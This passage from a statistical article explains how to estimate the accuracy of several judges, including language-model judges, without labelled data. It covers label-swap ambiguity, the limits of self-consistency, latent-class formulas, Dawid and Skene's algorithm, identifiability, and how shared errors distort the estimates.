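Ruling out only judges that are exactly useless may not be enough. *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) studies parameters that the data cannot identify at certain points and can barely identify near them. If such a parameter has no natural limits, a valid confidence set must be unbounded most of the time near those points. Similar results hold for parameters confined to a range, such as prevalence. In these problems, the usual interval of an estimate plus or minus a multiple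 of its standard error has no guaranteed coverage above zero, and resampling the data does not fix this.

### Swapping right and wrong

Even assumptions that rule out uninformative judges can leave two opposite conclusions possible. Swapping "acceptable" and "unacceptable" throughout any answer key leaves the verdicts unchanged, but prevalence θ becomes 1 − θ, sensitivity becomes 1 minus the old specificity, specificity becomes 1 minus the old sensitivity, and every accuracy *a* becomes 1 − *a*.

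If the only acceptable answers in the running example are the 255 that all three judges accepted, the judges have identical scores, because each accepted 500 answers.

| | Only the 255 are acceptable | All except the 255 are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 100% | 32.9% |
| Each judge's specificity | 67.1% | 0% |
| Each judge's accuracy | 75.5% | 24.5% |

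Assuming conditional independence does not rule out the swap, because the swap only renames the two classes and does not change how the verdicts vary within each. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) make that assumption for three or more classifiers in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* and still find an "inherent ±1 sign ambiguity". They resolve it by also assuming that more than half of the classifiers beat chance, meaning that each of those classifiers has an average of sensitivity and specificity above 50%.

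It is usually reasonable to assume that judges do better than chance, but the assumption can be false for all of them at once. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven openly available models whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, using three prompts and two datasets with human labels. All seven models did no better than chance on the harder dataset when the prompt withheld the reference answer, though they beat chance in the other 35 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The harder dataset's sample had only 100 items, 24 of them correct, so the individual error rates are imprecise. Even so, a statistical model that used no labels and assumed better-than-chance judges tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

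Examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers does not avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search trains a small classifier on this activity to give a claim and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. Its inventors hoped that few features other than knowledge would have this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no feature of the questions can meet both conditions perfectly. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, several unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and often detected the added word instead.

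A classifier can separate true claims from false ones without showing which group is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) resolved this for their unsupervised classifiers by treating as true whichever group gave the better score, but computing that score requires labels.

### Asking the same model again

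Evaluators often ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers, called self-consistency, as a sign that the answer is right. Repetition can show that a model is unsure, but it cannot show that a steady answer is correct, because the model may misread the question every time. The proof does not change when *y* in the mixture equation is a list of 50 answers instead of three.

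Zhang and Martinez measured how little the repetitions added. They collected ten verdicts per item and used the human labels to calculate ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item among items with the same label. The number of independent verdicts that *N* repetitions are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

On the easier dataset, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. As the number of verdicts grows, the formula approaches a limit of 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5, even unlimited repetitions would be equivalent to only two independent verdicts.

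Treating the repetitions as independent makes a judge seem much more accurate than it is. In a statistical model that assumes independence, unanimity is evidence of very low error rates, because ten independent verdicts would rarely all repeat the same mistake. Such a model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect answers accepted never contained the value calculated from the labels.

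Zhang and Martinez got better results by assuming that each item has its own chance of acceptance and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, five verdicts per item are enough to identify the error rates for almost all parameter values if the judge beats chance. On the easier dataset, the new 95% intervals contained the correct value about 90% of the time, but on average they covered about half of the full range. The assumed curve made the repetitions informative. Verdicts can contradict that assumption but cannot confirm it, because they would also fit a world in which the judge ignores the labels.

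### How often a model agrees with itself and is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest direct test of self-consistency as a confidence signal. Participants in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, then checked whether that answer was correct.

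Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ran from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement therefore carried some information everywhere, but not much. These are the results on GPQA, where the participants used overlapping sets of questions:

| Model | Majority answer correct | Agreement of 80% or more | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
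| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1 model's repeated answers agreed most often, but they were slightly less accurate than the mini version's on the same questions. Sampling chance does not explain its confident mistakes, because on 28% of the GPQA questions every participant who ran the model got a wrong answer with high agreement.

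Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content as before on only 35% of them. A smaller check of Anthropic's models also found errors among consistent answers. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and 20% of its answers that reached 80% agreement were wrong.

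The 48% figure needs some caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Althoubi (2026) notes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that the missing versions limit how precisely the figure can be interpreted. A few GPQA labels also look wrong. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded model versions from April 2025 and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy, though only on 48 questions. Results from models of that age are weak evidence about the error rates of current ones.

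Newer models did much better on easier material. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance, rewording each question in up to ten ways. Only 5.8% of the answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Consistency was a useful filter, but it still let through 60% of the errors, mainly because about 90% of the answers passed. In 78% of the errors that passed, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

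A detector that looks for variation between answers cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A standard detector of this type separated these errors from correct answers about as well as chance or worse, although it did well on errors that varied. This result is nearly true by definition, since the researchers had selected errors without variation. More worryingly, the repeated errors did not become rarer as models grew, while the varying ones did.

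Changing a setting can also change what agreement means. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, leaving everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA, for example, the chance rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so it did not make majority voting worse overall. But a user who sees only that the answers agree more often cannot tell how much of the increase comes from more correct answers and how much from wrong answers that match more often.

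High agreement accompanied an error rate of 48% in one of these studies and 5.8% in another. The two studies used different models, questions and measures of agreement, and both needed labels to measure the error rate. An evaluator with only the answers would not know which figure was closer to the error rate on a new task.

### What can break the deadlock

The proof fails if outside information requires *f*₁ and *f*₀ to differ. An assumption about how the judges' errors are related can provide that information. Under conditional independence, judges whose verdicts didn't depend on the labels would also be independent of one another, so judges 1 and 2 in the running example would agree on about 50% of the answers. They agree on 74%, so under this assumption their verdicts must depend on the labels.

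A similar restriction applies across batches of items. Suppose a judge says yes to 70% of one batch and 40% of another, and the evaluator assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Then the judge's yes rates on acceptable and unacceptable answers must differ by at least 30 percentage points. Neither restriction identifies which class is acceptable, so the label swap remains possible.

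Knowing one judge's error rate can narrow the possible accuracies of the others. If earlier testing shows that judge 1 is right on exactly 90% of these answers, then judge 2, which disagrees with it on 26%, must have an accuracy between 64% and 84%. By the same argument, judge 3's accuracy is between 56% and 76%. Chen and colleagues show that minimum values for sensitivity and specificity also bound prevalence, even when the judges' errors depend on one another in unknown ways.

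Labels help most directly, because they tie some verdicts to the truth. In the seven combinations where the judges did no better than chance, Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels of 10% of the items, and the average error in estimated prevalence fell from 0.27 to 0.04. They chose the labelled items to match the true mix of correct and incorrect answers, so a random sample would have done somewhat worse. But a handful of labels may not be enough to ensure that the answers are ranked the right way round. Six of 15 fits still ranked them in reverse when the judges were only slightly better than chance and five to seven items were labelled.

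## Estimating accuracy from agreement when errors are independent

Judges 1 and 2 in the running example agree on 74% of the answers. If their errors are conditionally independent, they can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the label. How far their agreement exceeds chance then depends on how well they respond to it, and adding a third judge gives the evaluator enough comparisons to work out each judge's accuracy.

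Conditional independence is a strong assumption. If judge 2 wrongly rejects 20% of the acceptable answers, it must reject 20% of those that judge 1 rejected and 20% of those that judge 1 accepted. The assumption fails if both judges make more mistakes on technical answers, because each is then more likely to be wrong where the other is wrong. The calculations below assume conditional independence.

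### Solving the running example

The simplest case is one in which each judge is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers. Two judges with accuracies *x* and *y* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*a* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

2*a* − 1 = (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1)

Let *b* be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong. Twice the agreement rate between two judges, minus 1, equals the product of their *b* values.

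| Pair | Agreement rate | Twice the rate minus 1 | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 | *b*₁*b*₂ |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 | *b*₁*b*₃ |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 | *b*₂*b*₃ |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels *b*₂ and *b*₃:

*b*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *b*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then *b*₂ is 0.6 and *b*₃ is 0.4, and the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, all three signs flip and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. This is the label swap again, and assuming independence does not rule it out. All three products are positive, so the judges are either all better than chance or all worse. The evaluator therefore only needs to assume that at least one judge beats chance to pick the first solution.

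If half the answers are acceptable, these accuracies reproduce all eight counts in the example. We can also use them to estimate how reliable individual verdicts are. All three judges should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the answers and wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%, so about 504 of the 510 unanimous verdicts are correct. Without the independence assumption, any number of those 510 could be correct, from none to all. On the 110 answers where the other two judges outvote judge 1, judge 1 is right about 54 times and wrong about 56 times, so the majority is barely more likely to be right than judge 1.

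Treating the 1,000 answers as a sample adds a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points for judge 1 and about 4 points for each of the others. With labels for all 1,000 answers, judge 1's margin would have been about 2 points.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Most judges are better at recognizing one class than the other, so the general problem has a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, plus the prevalence θ. Conditional independence turns the pattern shares *f*₁ and *f*₀ into products. Writing *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, the share of answers with the pattern yes-yes-no is

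*p*(yes, yes, no) = θ · *Se*₁ · *Se*₂ · (1 − *Se*₃) + (1 − θ) · (1 − *Sp*₁) · (1 − *Sp*₂) · *Sp*₃

Every other pattern has an equation of the same form. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* gives this form for any number of tests. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because an unobserved category, here the label, generates the observed verdicts.

With *R* judges there are 2*R* + 1 unknowns and 2^*R* possible patterns. The patterns' shares must add up to 1, so only 2^*R* − 1 of the shares are free to vary. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of unknowns with the number of free shares.

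| Judges | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

It takes at least three judges for the equations to determine every unknown. Four judges leave six spare frequencies, which the evaluator can use to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig suggest using three to five judges.

A second population can replace the third judge. If the judges' error rates are the same in both populations, the second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, while the two judges produce three more free frequencies there, for a total of six unknowns and six frequencies. With one judge, each new population adds one unknown and one frequency, so there are always two more unknowns than frequencies.

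Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, because some may repeat information in the others. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes an example due to Goodman with three classes and four yes/no judges. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but the frequencies that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit the same data.

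### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved the case with six equations and six unknowns. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, without needing to know who was infected. The data came from 555 people in a southern US school district and 1,322 in a Missouri sanatorium.

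| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 14 | 887 |
| Positive on Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Positive on Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Negative on both tests | 528 | 367 |

They found the solution by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Simple algebra gives the same values. When sensitivity and specificity differ, *b* naturally extends to sensitivity + specificity − 1, which reduces to the earlier definition when the two are equal.

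1. A test's positive rate is its false positive rate plus θ*b*. Subtracting one population's rate from the other's removes the false positives and leaves *b* times the difference in prevalence. This comes to 0.662 for Mantoux and 0.6575 for Tine.
2. Within one population, the covariance of the two tests is the share positive on both minus the product of the two positive rates. Under conditional independence it equals θ(1 − θ) times both *b* values. It is 0.0239 in the school district and 0.1856 in the sanatorium.
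3. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two differences in step 1 cancels both *b* values. What remains is θ(1 − θ) divided by the squared difference in prevalence, which is 0.0549 for the school district and 0.4264 for the sanatorium.
4. These are two equations in two unknown prevalences. The solutions are 2.7% and 71.7%, or their mirror images, 97.3% and 28.3%.

Hui and Walter chose the first pair by assuming that the established test is better than chance. Its false negative rate is then 3.4% and its false positive rate 0.7%. The Tine test's rates are 3.1% and 1.6%.

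The sanatorium study also included 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and the two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The match is encouraging but only a weak independent check, because the patients came from the same study as one of the two samples. It also doesn't cover false positives.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the error rates are the same in both places. A test may well detect advanced disease in sanatorium patients more easily than a mild infection in a schoolchild, and the data can't be used to check this because all six equations are needed to solve for the six unknowns. The two prevalences must also differ, because if they are equal, the differences in step 1 are both zero and step 3 divides by zero.

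Slote and Lee (2024), in *Unlocking Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine learning, with classifiers as the tests and, for example, separate data centers as the populations. When there is only one population, they propose splitting it by clustering similar items. A random split would be useless because both halves would have the same prevalence. Splitting by features can make the prevalences differ, but it can also separate easy items from hard ones, which makes the error rates differ too. Slote and Lee suggest checking conditional independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but this test needs more independent frequencies than unknowns, which two classifiers in two populations don't provide.

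### Closed formulas for three judges

For three judges and one population, Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas that need only a calculator. Write *p*₁ for the share of items that judge 1 accepts, and *c*₁₂, *c*₁₃ and *c*₂₃ for the covariances of the three pairs. Then

*Se*₁ = *p*₁ + √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃) · √((1 − θ)/θ)

*Sp*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ + √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃) · √(θ/(1 − θ))

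The formulas start from *p*₁ because a judge whose verdicts carried no information would accept that share of both classes. They then add an amount that grows with the judge's association with the other two judges, relative to the association between those two.

The prevalence comes from the three-way association *t*. To get it, subtract each judge's average verdict (counting yes as 1 and no as 0), multiply the three deviations for each item, and average over the items. With

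*V* = *t* / √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃)

the prevalence, once we assume that the judges beat chance, is

θ = ½ (1 − *V*/√(4 + *V*²))

(The working paper prints one sign in its prevalence formula incorrectly. The version here reproduces the estimate in the paper.)

Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence θ depends only on *V*. One explanation is that, under conditional independence, the label is the only thing the three judges' verdicts have in common, and *V* equals the label's skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness. The skewness of a two-valued label is (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is zero if half the items are positive and large and positive if positives are rare.

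In the running example, the covariances are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, and *t* is zero because the yes and no counts mirror each other. The prevalence is therefore 50%, and judge 1's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The general formulas give the same result as the earlier solution, without its assumption that each judge is equally accurate on both classes.

Pepe and Janes applied the formulas to three hearing tests given to 666 people and estimated the first test's sensitivity at 0.841. Each person's true status was known, so the actual sensitivity could be calculated, and it was 0.664. The estimate was too high because the tests tended to make the same errors.

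### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

With more judges or more than two possible labels, evaluators generally solve the equations numerically. The standard procedure comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on errors in patient records, and their data included ratings by five anaesthetists of the same patients' fitness for surgery. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, and the algorithm alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the error rates:

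1. Give each item a provisional probability of being positive, for instance by taking the majority verdict as correct.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. An item with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive item and 0.3 of a negative one. Calculate the prevalence and each judge's error rates as if the labels were known.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate each item's probability from the verdicts on it.
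4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the running example, taking the majority as correct gives starting accuracy estimates of 89%, 85% and 77%. Bayes' rule then discounts some majorities more than others. The probability that the majority is right falls from 100% to 70% if judges 2 and 3 outvote judge 1, but only to 93% if judges 1 and 2 outvote judge 3. The next estimates are 87.8%, 82.4% and 72.4%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and two rounds later the estimates are 88.1%, 81.4% and 70.6%, still slowly approaching 90%, 80% and 70%.

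Each round of the algorithm produces estimates that make the observed data at least as probable as before, but it can stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better solution exists. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the algorithm has no stronger guarantee. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the best fit.

The starting point also determines which class the algorithm labels positive. Starting from the majority vote assumes that majorities are usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to yes/no verdicts from language models, explicitly picks the orientation that agrees better with the majority. The study uses the fitted probabilities to measure how uncertain each item's label is. That measure cannot show whether the panel as a whole is usually wrong, because it stays the same when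 the classes are swapped and a 90% probability of one class becomes a 90% probability of the other.

### When the solution is unique

No algorithm can find a unique answer if the equations don't have one. The main guarantee that they do is a theorem by Kruskal from the 1970s, which Allman and colleagues apply to latent-class models. Suppose there are *r* possible labels and three judges, and for each judge draw up a table with one row per label. The row gives the probability of each verdict when that label is correct. The judge's Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* such that, however one chooses *I* rows of the table, none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If every label occurs and

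*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2

then the data determine all the error rates and the share of each label, apart from the names of the labels.

With two labels, the three ranks must add up to at least 6. Each judge's table has only two rows, so its rank can be at most 2, and all three judges reach 2 only if the two rows in each table differ. A judge's rows are the same only if it says yes equally often to positive and negative items, which makes *b* zero. All three judges' answers must therefore carry some information about the label, though each judge's may carry very little. If one judge ignores the label, the ranks add up to only 5.

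Allman and colleagues show that the exceptions are rare. They call the model generically identifiable, meaning that the parameter values where identification fails have zero volume in the space of all values, as a line has zero area in a square. Error rates drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among the exceptions.

The result extends to more labels by dividing the judges into three groups and treating each group as one judge with many possible verdicts. For *r* labels, 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 yes/no judges are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three judges for two labels, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. Fewer judges are needed if each can give more kinds of verdict. For example, three are enough when the labels are "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie", and each judge can give all three verdicts. The theorem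 assumes that the number of labels is known, and it doesn't establish which label is which, so three labels can be assigned in six ways.

### Near the exceptions

Estimates go wrong well before the judges reach an exception, and real judges can come close to one, so the exceptions matter in practice even though they have zero volume.

If judge 3's answers don't depend on the true label, its covariances with the other two judges are zero. The evaluator can see that judge 3 is useless, but the other two judges give only three frequencies, which cannot determine five unknowns. If judge 3 is nearly useless, the formulas divide one small, noisy number by another. For example, under independence, judges with true accuracies of 60%, 55% and 55% agree in pairs on 51%, 51% and 50.5% of the answers. With 1,000 answers, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so an observed rate could easily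 fall below 50%. If only one does, the formula for *b*₁² gives a negative number and there is no solution.

Extreme prevalence causes the same trouble, because every covariance contains the factor θ(1 − θ), which shrinks towards zero as one class disappears. Walter and Irwig analyze three readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model put the prevalence at 5.4%, or about 91 men. These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

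| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.1% (0.4) | 3.5% (0.5) | 1.0% (0.3) |
| False negative rate | 23.5% (11.2) | 35.6% (17.1) | 25.1% (11.9) |

The false positive rates are precise because there were about 1,600 men without the condition. But reader 2 could have missed anywhere from 1% to 70% of the affected men, taking two standard errors either side of the estimate. This range is wide partly because few men were affected and partly because the researchers didn't know which men they were. If they had known who the 91 were, the standard error would have been about 5 points instead of 17.

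Near an exception, the standard errors become unreliable, as Dufour's results on weakly identified parameters imply. Collecting more items helps as long as the judges have some information, though the evaluator may need a great many. In the symmetric case, halving all three *b* values cuts every product to a quarter, so the evaluator needs roughly 16 times as many items to measure each product with the same relative precision.

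### Methods that use many judges at once

Ten judges form 45 pairs, and formulas that use three judges at a time leave most of that information unused. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses all the pairs together, with a spectral method. The covariance of judges *i* and *j* is θ(1 − θ)*b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, so apart from its diagonal, the covariance table is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it is built from one number per judge. Its leading eigenvector gives the judges' *b* values up to a common factor, so sorting the eigenvector's entries ranks the judges by the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

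The common factor depends on the prevalence, so the method could rank judges but not measure their accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues found the prevalence by also using the three-way associations, which have the same eigenvector but a different factor, and comparing the two factors. With three judges, the comparison reduces to Pepe and Janes's *V*. Each judge's overall yes rate then makes it possible to calculate its sensitivity and specificity separately. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items. The calculation doesn't depend on a good initial guess, and its result can serve as the starting point for the EM algorithm.

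*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, starts from agreement rates instead. One application was NELL, a program that learned categories such as "city" from web text using several classifiers, including one that looked at the spelling of a phrase and another that looked at the words around it. The running example uses the paper's formula for three classifiers with independent errors.

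The agreement formula requires errors to be independent across all items taken together, so conditional independence is not enough. The requirement fails if judges err more often on one class than the other. Suppose half the items are positive and three judges each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, with conditionally independent errors. Their true accuracy is 75%. All three do worse on the positive items, so their errors coincide more often there, and each pair agrees on 67% of the items. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 79%. Pepe and Janes's formulas would give the correct rates from the same verdicts.

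Platanios and colleagues also tried dropping the independence assumption. *N* classifiers then give 2^*N* − *N* − 1 equations for 2^*N* − 1 unknowns, which is *N* too few. Of the infinitely many solutions, they chose the one with errors as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true error rates on two real datasets, which is good evidence that the errors in those datasets were only mildly dependent. It does not show that the least dependent solution is right elsewhere, and in the running example the rule would return 90%, 80% and 70%.

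These methods are still in use. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses the method of Jaffe and colleagues to combine classifiers that search collider data for signs of unknown particles. Nobody can label the data for these particles because they have not yet been discovered.

When judges score on a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model needs a five-by-five table for each judge, with 20 free entries, and a few hundred items are too few to estimate them reliably. For panels of language models, Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses the order of the scores to reduce this to five parameters per judge for each quality rated: four thresholds, and one number for how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's model needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct.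 On three benchmarks, the combined scores matched human ratings better than those of the other score aggregators tested. However, the method estimates how good each item is relative to the others, not how often a judge is right. It also still assumes that the judges' ratings are independent once an item's quality is fixed.

Other successors drop that assumption and model the dependence. Examples are *Unsupervised ensemble learning with dependent classifiers*, by Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which covers language models acting as judges.

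### Checking whether the method applies

An evaluator who wants to report accuracies estimated this way should be able to defend each of these conditions without appealing to the estimates themselves:

- Each item has exactly one correct label, and the number of possible labels is known.
- There are at least three informative judges, or two informative judges and two populations. In the second case, the prevalences must differ while the error rates stay the same. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists constant error rates among the core assumptions of Hui and Walter's approach.
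- Within each class, one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. For language models it is doubtful from the start, since, as Chen and colleagues note, they share training data and alignment procedures.
- Neither class is very rare in the sample.
- The items are separate draws from the population, and near-duplicates do not inflate the count.
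- Outside evidence shows that a particular judge, or most of them, beats chance.

The third condition is the hardest to justify. The published version of Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the justification must rest partly on a clear definition of the condition being diagnosed and on knowledge of how the test results arise. A panel of judges would need a written standard for "acceptable" and some explanation of why each judge makes its mistakes.

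Even when the conditions look plausible, the data may be too weak to support an estimate. One sign is that the estimate changes with the starting point of the fitting procedure while the fit stays the same. This happened in *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 specimens from foot wounds, when the researchers fitted a model to only two tests, a genetic test (PCR) and a laboratory culture. They rightly did not interpret the result. When they added a third test, the new model put the genetic test's sensitivity and the culture's specificity at exactly 100%. Such estimates are another sign of weak data, because they lie at the edge of the possible range, where the usual standard errors don't apply. With 93 specimens, they more likely reflect a small sample than a perfect test.

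Impossible values are more informative. Suppose judge 1 agrees with each of the others on 80% of the items, those two agree with each other on 60%, and every judge says yes half the time, with the yes and no counts mirroring each other. Then *b*₁² is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.8, and judge 1's estimated accuracy is 117%. In a large sample, this proves that the errors are not independent. Pepe and Janes therefore go slightly too far in writing that three tests can reveal nothing about the validity of the assumption, since some patterns can refute it, although none can confirm it.

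A fourth judge makes the check stricter, because under conditional independence the products *c*₁₂*c*₃₄, *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ and *c*₁₄*c*₂₃ must all be equal. The evaluator can also solve for judge 1 three times, using a different pair of the other judges each time. If the three solutions differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least two of the judges share errors.

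## How shared errors change the estimate without changing the data

The estimates of 90%, 80% and 70% for the three judges in the running example depend entirely on the assumption of conditional independence. With only three judges, the estimates use all the observed frequencies, leaving none to test that assumption. Judges with quite different accuracies could have produced the same eight counts if their errors were correlated.

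### Two explanations of the same table

The table below shows how many of the 1,000 answers each combination of judges gets wrong in two possible worlds. In the independent world, the judges have the accuracies estimated above and their errors are unrelated. In the shared-error world, each pair of judges shares a blind spot. In both worlds, half the answers in every row are acceptable, so the errors are unrelated to the label.

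| Judges who are wrong | Independent world | Shared-error world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 510 |
| Judge 1 only | 56 | 0 |
| Judge 2 only | 126 | 20 |
| Judge 3 only | 216 | 60 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 54 | 110 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 24 | 130 |
| Judges 1 and 2 | 14 | 170 |
| All three | 6 | 0 |

The evaluator can see when one judge disagrees with the other two, but not which judges are wrong. Judge 1 disagrees with the others when only it is wrong or when only judges 2 and 3 are wrong. This happens on 56 + 54 = 110 answers in the independent world and 0 + 110 = 110 in the shared-error world. The corresponding counts are 126 + 24 = 150 and 20 + 130 = 150 for judge 2, and 216 + 14 = 230 and 60 + 170 = 230 for judge 3. The judges are unanimous on the other 510 answers in both worlds. Each of these totals splits evenly between yes and no, so the counts of all eight possible vote patterns are the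 same in both worlds.

The judges' accuracies differ between the two worlds, and in the shared-error world every judge makes 300 mistakes and is right on 70% of the answers. A majority vote is right whenever at most one judge is wrong. Its accuracy is 90.2% in the independent world, slightly better than the best judge, and 59% in the shared-error world, worse than any of them. On the 490 answers that split the panel, the majority is right 398 times if errors are independent but only 80 times if they are shared, so it is better to follow the majority in the first case and the minority in the second.

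More verdicts in the same proportions would fit both worlds equally well. Assuming that the judges beat chance doesn't help either, because they beat chance in both worlds.

The reason lies in a term that the agreement equation left out. Let *s*₁₂ be the share of answers on which judges 1 and 2 are both wrong, minus the share that their error rates would produce by chance. When errors are unrelated to the label, the full equation is

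2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *b*₁*b*₂ + 4*s*₁₂

where *a*₁₂ is the agreement rate and *b* is again twice a judge's accuracy minus 1. In the shared-error world every *b* is 0.4, so every product is 0.16. Judges 1 and 2 are both wrong on 17% of the answers, compared with 9% by chance, so *s*₁₂ is 0.08 and the right-hand side is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, as observed. For the other two pairs *s* is 0.04 and 0.02, which gives the observed 0.32 and 0.24. Three agreement rates now have to determine six unknowns, and independence solves the problem by setting three of them to zero. When that is wrong, according to *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, the formulas for three tests "clearly have no basis".

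Even a small amount of shared error changes the estimates. Suppose *s*₁₂ is 0.02, meaning that judges 1 and 2 are both wrong on 20 more answers than chance would produce, and the other pairs are independent. Then *b*₁*b*₂ is 0.40 instead of 0.48, and the accuracies are 86.5%, 77.4% and 71.9%.

Errors shared by two judges can also make a third look worse than it is. If judge 3 is always right, judges 1 and 2 are both wrong on the 230 answers where judge 3 disagrees with them. Assuming the judges err independently, the evaluator would estimate judge 3's accuracy at 70% and rank it last.

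### Why the estimates are often too high

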